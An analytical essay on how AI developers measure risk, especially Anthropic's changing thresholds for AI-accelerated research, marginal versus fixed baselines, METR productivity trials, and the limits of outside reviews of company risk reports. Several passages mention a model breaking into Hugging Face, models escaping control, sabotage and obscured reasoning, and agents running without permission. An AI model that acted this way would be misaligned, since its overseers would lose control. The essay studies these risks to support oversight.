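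2. If Anthropic finds that the industry's total risk is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish more. It has to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.
3. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trust is a separate body that elects most of the board. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide, and then inform the board and the trust.

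The duty to report absolute risk is the most useful of these requirements. A company that reports only marginal risk can describe each release as a small addition and never mention how large the total has become. But Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major role, and it avoids some of the requirements if it answers no to either. The extra approval also comes from Anthropic's own governance.

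Anthropic also made some promises that depend on competitors, about models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay its own until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

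The promises do not cover a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the case that worries Anthropic most. Both promises require strong or clear evidence, so they also do not apply when Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the necessary information. It adds that it may still pause in other circumstances, and would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer.

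GovAI worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that Anthropic would not keep. That seems right as a judgment of the document. A promise to stop regardless of rivals is worth little if the company will rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep, and readers can plan better if they know this in advance.

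### Can a company judge its rivals?

Williams and colleagues (2025) accept that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, but they criticize using a competitor's model as the baseline. A company that wants to lower its safeguards because of a rival has to get three judgments right.

A developer must first judge whether the rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Developers struggle to do this even for their own models. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, despite having full access to the model. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. For a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on published scores, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.

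The company must then judge whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and testing a model from outside may not reveal what its developer did before release. A rival may also get the same protection with a different technique. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

A rival's abilities and safeguards are easiest to judge when its model is open-weight, because anyone can test the model at length and check whether its safeguards survive retraining. Companies could also test each other's closed models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Without such tests, a company has room to choose the estimate that suits it. Overestimating a rival's abilities or underestimating its safeguards makes it easier for a company to justify lowering its own safeguards. The rival may also have little interest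 in correcting the estimate if doing so would reveal to a competitor how its defences work.

Finally, the company must judge whether lowering its safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. For deliberate misuse, that would be true only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that all three conditions hold. If 30 percent of the 90 people in the earlier example had never heard of the rival's model or found it too hard to run, the company's safeguards would deny help to 27 people. The best-known chatbots probably attract the most people who would not look any further, so their safeguards may matter more than a comparison of capabilities suggests. Even people who do switch could gain from using both models, because one might be better at planning and the other at solving laboratory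 problems.

For accidents, a rival's carelessness is a much weaker excuse. If a chatbot sometimes encourages users to harm themselves, a second chatbot with the same fault puts its own users at risk too. The same is true of losing control of a model. Suppose each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one escapes is

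1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%

The second model nearly doubles the risk, so its marginal risk is almost as large as its absolute risk. If escaped models could help each other, the total risk would be even higher.

The problem would remain even if every company judged perfectly, because several companies can each be right that their own safeguards make no difference. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts hold all the operators liable, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for the illness. A company that lowers its safeguards after a rival does may be in a similar legal position, and its earlier safeguards would be evidence that it knew about the risk.

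European transport regulators use a safer comparison. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so each improvement can raise the minimum standard. The AI clauses can lower the standard because they let a company use the developer with the weakest safeguards as its baseline.

The critique is less useful on the problem of one company pausing alone. It shows that a company could easily be wrong to think its safeguards make no difference, but the company might be right and still fear losing its lead by keeping them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards can be costly, but note that a reputation for safety can also attract customers and staff. They suggest that a government or another body may need to monitor the total risk, because no single developer has the information or the incentive to do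 so.

### Ten small steps

Jide Alaga and Michael Chen named the two main kinds of baseline in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only 2023 technology, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent about specifying which one they used, and warned that with post-AI baselines each model could look safe while the total risk became unacceptable.

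Suppose ten companies each release one model, and each release raises the risk of a catastrophe by 5 percent of its previous level. After ten releases, the risk is

1.05¹⁰ = 1.63

times what it was at the start. Every company's policy forbids releases that raise the risk by more than 25 percent.

| Release | Increase on a post-AI baseline | Increase on a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
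| 2nd | 5% | 10% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |

All ten companies stay far below the limit and report their results accurately when the baseline includes existing AI models, but the fifth release crosses the limit when the baseline is fixed.

The small steps are also hard to measure. Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of participants a trial needs to detect it, so detecting a 5 percent increase takes about a hundred times as many participants as detecting a 63 percent increase. The laboratory trial with 153 novices would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. Ten trials could each find no significant difference between a new model and the one before it, while the risk rose by 63 percent overall.

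Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons ("the best AI models as of 2023") and OpenAI's 2021 baseline for known weapons stay the same when other companies release more capable models.

A fixed baseline becomes a worse guide to individual decisions over time. Before the tenth release in the example, the risk is already 55 percent above its starting level. Blocking that release would prevent a rise from 55 to 63 percent, but it would not remove the risk added by the first nine. A small company with an ordinary model could face expensive requirements because of a danger that other companies had already created.

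The world also changes for reasons other than AI. Laboratory equipment may get cheaper, which makes an attack easier, or companies that sell DNA may screen their orders better, which makes it harder. If a developer compares people using a 2026 model with people using only the tools of 2021, it attributes all these changes to the model. Anthropic's wording avoids this in principle, because it holds only the AI models fixed and lets the rest of the world change. A trial could give the control group today's equipment and databases with a 2023 chatbot. Such a trial would become less realistic each year, as researchers did more of their work with AI and old models became harder to obtain.

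Alaga and Chen recommended that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer could also report both figures. In the example, the tenth company would report that its model added 5 percent to the current risk and that the total was 63 percent above the 2023 level. The 5 percent figure helps readers judge whether blocking this model would reduce the risk much, and the 63 percent figure whether the industry as a whole has raised the risk too much.

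With both figures, the company would still have to decide whether to release the model. If a model crosses the threshold measured against 2023, Anthropic's policy still allows the company to go ahead on the ground that its rivals have similar models, provided it meets the disclosure and approval requirements.

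## Estimating AI progress without AI, 2025-2026

A developer can measure how much a model helps people plan a weapon by withholding the model from some volunteers, but it can't easily do the same with its own research. Leading AI companies now use their models throughout the work of building the next ones, and none is known to keep a second research department without AI for comparison. They therefore have to estimate how fast they would be advancing without AI.

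The estimate matters because acceleration could compound, with each model speeding up the research that produces the next. In July 2026, staff of Google, OpenAI and other AI companies signed a statement, published by Jack Clark of Anthropic, warning that capabilities might advance too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They also conceded that the size of the acceleration was hard to predict.

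Until recently, developers could mostly avoid estimating how fast AI would progress without AI, because a model that failed at researchers' everyday tasks could hardly be doubling the pace of their research. In March 2024, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview then beat the best human scores on all of Anthropic's automated research tests. Anthropic could no longer cite low scores to rule out acceleration, and these results didn't show how large the acceleration was.

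### Three versions of Anthropic's threshold

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, set the threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic's 2025 policy had put the pace of progress in that fixed baseline period at roughly 35× a year in effective compute, so two years would be 35 × 35, or more than 1,000×.

Readers pointed out that the wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, version 3.1 specified doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, which is harder to reach. Anthropic said this didn't significantly change the policy's substance, although the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes". Five days after the new wording took effect, Anthropic published its finding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

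Version 3.4 followed in July. Anthropic now considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also considers it crossed if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

- Progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.
- It is also twice the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without such help.
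- Automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, computing power or general productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The policy gives an example of what doubling means. If computing power grows 3× in a year and training methods become 3× more efficient, effective compute grows 9×. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, and growth multiplies from year to year, so the result is 81× and not 18×:

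doubled growth = (baseline growth)² = 9² = 81

Progress must double both baselines, so the higher one sets the threshold. If Anthropic expected 9× this year but had once sustained 15×, effective compute would have to grow 15², or 225×. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold would therefore overestimate the pace without AI. Carbon developers also gain from a high baseline, but they want a large measured effect, whereas this company would want a small one.

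### When AI only prevents a slowdown

The July revision also settled how to treat progress that stays on trend only because of AI. Suppose effective compute grew 9× a year before AI helped with research, but the easy ideas then ran out, and without AI this year's growth would have been only 3×. That is half the pace, because 3× annual growth takes two years to reach 9×. If growth with AI is still 9×, AI has doubled the pace of progress even though the trend line has not changed.

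| What happened | Growth before AI helped | This year without AI | This year in fact | Dramatic acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offset a slowdown | 9× | 3× | 9× | No |
| AI made no difference | 9× | 9× | 9× | No |
| AI doubled a steady pace | 9× | 9× | 81× | Yes, if likely to increase further |
| More computing power doubled the pace | 9× | 81× | 81× | No |

In the changelog, Anthropic explains why it excludes a slowdown offset by AI. If other factors keep slowing progress while AI keeps speeding it up, there could be a strong argument that the trend will continue. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate. In its August risk report, it described the most acute danger as effective compute growing by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year, and called the doubling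 threshold a potential early warning.

The new wording is also more practical because the actual pace of progress is much easier to check than the pace without AI. A developer therefore can't claim or deny a doubling based only on an imagined slowdown. It still has to judge what caused any acceleration, because AI and extra computing power could produce the same 81×.

The threshold is meant as an early warning, but it could fail to provide one if the offset is temporary. If a chip shortage caused the slowdown, growth could jump from 9× to 81× when the shortage ended, without any improvement in the models' research ability.

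Some critics object more to changing thresholds as models approach them than to the new wording. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, a week before the cutoff date for the August risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the new wording harder to parse but fine. But he expects Anthropic and other leading companies to modify a threshold, or find another way around it, whenever a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He would allow some loosening of the rules, though he wants a much higher bar for it, especially when a company is about to need the change.

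The revision probably didn't affect the August result, because Anthropic estimated that its research was less than twice as fast even compared with having no AI. But the revision removed a case that could soon have applied, and Anthropic made it when its models were closer to the threshold than ever before.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 measures AI self-improvement against a fixed 2024 baseline. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

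OpenAI's High threshold is about researchers' productivity, which Anthropic explicitly excludes, so a model could reach High long before it doubled the pace of progress. OpenAI's fivefold test for Critical is far more demanding than Anthropic's doubling. In Anthropic's example, progress at five times the normal pace would turn 9× into 9⁵, or about 59,000×.

OpenAI compares its pace with 2024, so it doesn't have to estimate what the current year would have been like without AI. It still has to decide what counts as a generation and whether the model caused the speed-up.

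### Developers who thought they were faster

The simplest way to estimate acceleration is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR tested whether such answers are reliable. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

The developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed AI had saved them about 20 percent of their time. For example, a task that would have taken 10 hours without AI took 11.9 hours with it, but felt as though it had taken 8.

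The slowdown found in the trial is out of date. The developers used models from early 2025, many had little experience with the tools, and they knew their own code unusually well. But the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

METR (2026) then collected new data to see how much more recent tools helped. This time it couldn't keep a proper control group, because many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI, since those tasks might have been randomly assigned to be done without it. The remaining data suggested that AI saved returning developers about 18 percent of their time and new recruits about 4 percent, but neither figure was statistically significant.

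These refusals probably hid some of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, five would take 2 hours each and the other five would take 9 hours each.

| Tasks in the trial | Time without AI | Time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 hours | 55 hours | 45% |
| Only the five that AI barely helps with | 50 hours | 45 hours | 10% |

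If the developer withholds the five tasks on which AI is most useful, the trial measures a saving of 10 percent instead of 45. This selection shrinks the measured effect, whereas selection in a voluntary carbon scheme inflates it, because the plants with the most generous baselines join. The trial's underestimate also gets worse as models improve, since fewer people will agree to work without them.

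### Eight times as much code

Companies can also look at output. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Anthropic reported that each contributor was merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Researchers also choose questions, design experiments, interpret results and talk to colleagues. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a standard economic formula to estimate the overall effect. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, then

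research output = √(code × other work)

Suppose AI helps only with code. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If researchers had spent only a quarter of their time coding, the same formula would give a factor of 8^¼, or about 1.7.

Kwa also varied how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. This hardly changed the answer, because the eightfold increase in code suggests that researchers find the extra code worth having. If extra code were useless without a matching increase in other work, they would put the time saved on coding into that other work. Even if coding took no time at all, they could only double their other work, so they would need only twice as much code.

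That argument makes the doubtful assumptions that researchers spend their time sensibly and that a line of code is as valuable as before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (plausible range 1.2 to 2.6). AI also makes it easy to write tools and charts that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Some of Anthropic's extra code goes into products instead of research.

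Faster researchers also need computing power for their experiments. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested a formula that raises researchers' speed-up to the power of 0.55 when computing power stays the same. The table applies it to three views of Anthropic's code.

| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Researchers' output | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as before | 8.0× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
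| 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| 1.5 times as many lines, and half of it nearly worthless | 2.7× | 1.6× | 1.3× |

Kwa thought that the output of Anthropic's researchers had probably more than doubled, and considered 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate. Code per contributor rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so Kwa doubted that more verbose code could explain most of the rise. Colleagues at METR disagreed, and one thought he had inferred too much from a single measure. Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by removing unnecessary lines from samples of human and AI code and comparing what remains.

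The estimate covers only help with coding. If AI also improves researchers' choice of experiments or their analysis, the true speed-up is higher.

### What it takes to double progress

Even a 1.8-fold increase in the speed of research falls well short of Anthropic's threshold, because training methods are only one source of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and training methods each contribute 3× a year. Faster researchers don't make computing power grow faster, so training methods would have to provide all of the extra growth:

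81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3³

AI would have to triple the speed of research to double overall progress. Training methods would then improve 27× in a year instead of 3×, which is three years of progress in one. If AI makes research only 1.8 times as fast, overall progress is about 1.4 times as fast.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. She estimates that research on training methods would have to go two to three times as fast. If computing power for experiments matters about as much as researchers' labour, then with the same computing power

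speed of research = √(labour)

and a two- to threefold speed-up needs the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour. Sustaining the faster pace takes still more, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra's rough guess is ten times, meaning that each researcher would work as though ten days passed for every day outside.

Cotra notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. That number may be too high. The developers in METR's first trial thought their tasks took 8 hours when they took 11.9, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, they would be about 8 times as productive. Their error could easily be larger or smaller, since they do different work with much better models.

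The estimate also depends heavily on the square root. If experiments depend more on computing power than on people, even a twelvefold gain in labour may not double progress. IFP, a Washington think tank, found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but concluded that the resulting acceleration is less well understood.

### The August 2026 estimate

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, estimated that AI sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. The company based this estimate on both general indicators of progress and tests of whether models could do its researchers' work.

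Anthropic measures the pace of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. To test whether models could replace its staff, it uses CoBench, a set of past internal technical problems. The model has to find the root cause of each problem, and Anthropic leaves out those that Mythos Preview already solves reliably. The index scores below come from 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese news report that credits them to an online commentator. Model 2 is an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release.

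| Model | Capability index | CoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 162.8 | 62.8% |

The index had followed a straight line for Anthropic's Opus models, but the Mythos models were several months ahead of that line. In April, Anthropic had attributed Mythos Preview's unusually large gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research, though it said it was less confident about the threshold than it had been for any earlier model. That attribution is also a counterfactual estimate, because it implies that Anthropic could have made the same gains without its models' help.

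A single jump can look like a small or a large acceleration, depending on the period measured. Suppose an index rises one point a month for years, jumps an extra six points, and then goes back to one point a month. Over a six-month period that includes the jump, it gains 12 points instead of 6, so progress appears twice as fast. Over a two-year period, it gains 30 instead of 24, so progress appears only 25 percent faster. It takes data from after the jump to tell whether the pace has changed.

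The later scores show little further acceleration. Mowshowitz treats 1.5 points on the index as about a month of progress, so the 3.9 points between Mythos Preview and Model 2 represent about two and a half months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a little more than three months before the report's cutoff date. However, Mowshowitz suspects the index understates Model 2's abilities, because Anthropic may have built it for internal research without the full range of general skills.

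The CoBench results support that suspicion. Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 had scored below its predecessor. Mowshowitz reads 85 percent as the score at which Anthropic thinks a model could fully replace its research staff, while 新智元 gives it as the human researchers' own success rate. Model 2 falls short on either reading. But a score of 85 percent would show only that a model could diagnose problems that people had already identified and solved, and researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on.

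Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic was less confident because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

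In September Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5.1's ability to accelerate its internal research was "in line with current trends". That trend already included a large contribution from earlier models, so a new model could match it and still leave research much faster than it would be without AI. Measuring each new model's marginal risk against its predecessors has the same problem, because the baseline already includes the risk those predecessors added.

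### Engineering and ideas

How far acceleration can go depends on which parts of research AI speeds up. In April Anthropic had described its own speed-up as concentrated in engineering, not in research judgment. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which seven go on engineering and three on finding and refining the idea. If AI makes the engineering ten times as fast, the whole project takes

3 + 7 ÷ 10 = 3.7 weeks

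which is 2.7 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time at all, the project would still take three weeks, so the speed-up could never exceed 3.3. If models also learned to find and refine ideas as well as people do, that limit would disappear.

### Estimates after August

By early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic had said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She thought the company had already met it.

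Cotra relied on a METR investigation that had access to confidential data from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities had been advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that the models covered in August had crossed the threshold by July 15, although it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

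With a range of 1.3 to 3, whether the threshold has been crossed depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2024 rules put the burden on the company, which could not have met it with an estimate centred on two. Under the July 2026 text, Anthropic considers the threshold crossed only "if we determine" that its conditions hold.

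## Outside reviews of developers' risk reports, 2025-2026

Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR read unpublished evidence behind some of its risk reports and publish criticisms. METR's review of one short section of the February 2026 risk report shows in unusual detail how Anthropic arrived at a reassuring estimate.

### A survey of 16 employees

In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not close to fully automating research, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. Anthropic's automated tests did little to support this. The model reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one set of research tests. On another set it scored 0.613, but Anthropic could rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher only if it scored below 0.6. Anthropic also thought the pace of progress had been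 fairly steady, but had low confidence in that estimate.

The argument therefore relied mainly on a survey. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether better software around the model could let it replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none believed the model met this threshold. Staff said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task on its own and didn't know enough about the company to set priorities. Their estimates of how much more productive the model made them ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent.

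METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how Anthropic arrived at "none". Five of the 16 people had initially chosen something other than the lowest available answer, which Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card but not in the risk report. Anthropic sent those five direct messages to clarify what they meant. By Anthropic's account, they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four ended up at the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no" because they were "clearly answering something different".

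| Stage | Lowest answer | Higher answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial responses | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the messages | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic reported it | 16 | 0 | 0 |

### METR's criticisms

The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen employees would have ticked the same box whether they each put the chance at 1 percent or 45 percent. Anthropic was using the survey to support a rating of "very low", but respondents could not report a very low probability.

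A cut-off at 50 percent can also make a small change in opinion look large. Suppose five employees think the chance is 60 percent and the other eleven think it is 10 percent. The average is 26 percent. If the five lower their estimates to 45 percent, the average falls only to 21 percent, but the number of people above the cut-off falls from five to zero.

METR also doubted that the staff could answer accurately even on a better form. In its 2025 trial, software developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. METR was especially sceptical of people's guesses about how much more a model could do with better tools when they had not used the model for long.

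The messages to the five employees were a further source of bias because Anthropic checked for mistakes in only one direction. Suppose two of the five had misread the question and would otherwise have chosen the lowest answer, while two of the other eleven had made the opposite mistake. The initial count of five would be correct because the errors cancel out. Questioning only the five would correct the first two errors but not the other two, so the count would fall to three. METR added that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

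The form's wording may have encouraged staff to give reassuring answers. Its title referred to "ASL 4", the next level of safeguards, and its opening line described the survey as a main input to deciding whether that level applied. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

Two of METR's criticisms would apply even if the survey had been perfect. One is that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out dramatic acceleration. Research could still go much faster if models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the overall direction. Anthropic's threshold covered dramatic acceleration too, but its argument dealt almost entirely with full automation.

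The other concerns fields besides AI. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for automation elsewhere, including weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of models' performance with that of experts in each field. METR did not investigate the question because it lacked the expertise.

METR graded each problem. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, while a "critical" one would probably change the conclusion.

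| Criticism | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0 to 50 percent | Significant |
| Staff are poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out dramatic acceleration | Significant |
| No argument that AI research is an early warning for other fields | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant |
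| Anthropic questioned only the staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording could lower the answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| Anthropic left out that the software improvements were to be "modest" | Minor |

It seems right to treat the small sample as a minor problem. Asking another hundred employees the same question would have given a more precise count of people below 50 percent, but that count still wouldn't have supported "very low".

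### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It wrote that if it had relied only on Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed and would have graded some of the problems as critical.

Anthropic gave METR confidential examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes, results from its capability index and details of how staff used the model. METR found this meaningful but not enough. Two further kinds of evidence persuaded it: its tests of the model on its own software tasks, and months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

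The second kind of evidence, public experience with a model, is available only after release. When METR finished its review in late April, Opus 4.6 had been on sale since February. Anthropic did not have those months of public experience when it decided to release the model. Such evidence is also unavailable for a model that a company keeps for internal use, such as Model 2, even though an internal model is the most likely to speed up the company's research.

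METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review on April 27. The updated version leaves out two of the nine criticisms because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report by making clear that one person had never directly answered the question and by adding the word "modest". These corrections would make the description of the survey more accurate but would not make the survey better evidence. METR advised readers to use the original version, which covered the report as Anthropic had first presented it.

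METR recommended that future surveys include an option such as "<1% chance" or let people write in any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and details of how long each person had used the model. Its most useful suggestion was to track quantities that don't depend on anyone's impressions, such as how quickly training methods become more efficient and how much the company spends on research.

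### What Anthropic let METR see

The review depended on access that Anthropic chose to give. METR could criticise the "<50%" option only because Anthropic had shared the questionnaire, which was not in the public report. Anthropic also shared its internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of progress.

In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. Anthropic also had a general power to veto the review, but it removed nothing and let METR publish. METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders might have noticed if no review had appeared, though they wouldn't have known why. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact text but not veto the review.

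Anthropic did not veto the review even though it was embarrassing, which is evidence of good faith. But a veto can affect a review without being used, because a reviewer that wants to publish and to be invited back has a reason to choose its criticisms carefully.

The arrangement grew out of a trial run in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its wishes in ways that led to catastrophe. The report described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations. METR reviewed drafts from August to October and had access to the full text and to answers from staff.

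For the pilot, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that it had not trained the model to hide an ability. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic first reported that its training put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could have taught the model to make its reasoning look harmless. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, but a reviewer who accepted it would have repeated it.

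METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them privately, but METR interviewed only one before it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. METR could not directly verify some of the numbers it received, including Anthropic's estimates of effective compute. It agreed that the risk of sabotage was low. Its final review listed three significant issues, down from six in an earlier draft.

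In the pilot, METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check the review only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. The later review of automated research spelled out the broader veto. Between those two reviews, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR issued that review in two versions too, because Anthropic was revising the report.

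### Four companies and a silent exit

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a broader METR exercise in early 2026. This time METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and made its own assessment of whether AI agents could start running without permission, rather than reviewing a company's argument. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), no company had the right to approve the public report, which gave METR more independence in that respect.

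| | Pilot review, 2025 | Automated-research review, 2026 | Four-company report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's argument about sabotage | Anthropic's argument about automated research | METR's own assessment of four companies |
| Confidential access | Full report, internal documents, one staff interview | Questionnaire, internal review, written answers | Internal models, and information about their use |
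| Company's control over publication | Review, informally limited to leaks | Redactions and a general veto | Redactions of its own information, and the option to withdraw |

Each company could also withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its confidential information. If six companies joined such an exercise and the two with the worst results left, readers would see a report on four companies and not know that two had withdrawn. There is no evidence that this happened in 2026, but the terms would have hidden it.

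Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that several interesting details had been removed without notice in the text.

METR said it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It faces pressure similar to that on the pollution auditors in Gujarat, except that it risks losing access instead of fees. Randomly assigning auditors helped in Gujarat, but this requires a regulator because companies that choose their own auditors can avoid the ones they don't want.

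### When Anthropic must have a review

Anthropic's policy says it will work towards regular public reviews by outsiders, but it makes a review compulsory only when two conditions hold:

- The risk report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research.
- The public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that the redactions remove so much important information that a reader can't meaningfully judge the conclusions.

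Anthropic's own estimate therefore helps determine whether anyone has to check that estimate. If Anthropic underestimates how much its models speed up its research, and so concludes that they haven't crossed the threshold, it doesn't have to bring in a reviewer.

Anthropic also faces more consequences for concluding too early that it has crossed the threshold than for concluding this too late. A premature conclusion means it has to pay for a review and may have to delay its models under its promises about competitors. The policy imposes no penalty for a late conclusion, and Anthropic doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company that the evidence was close.

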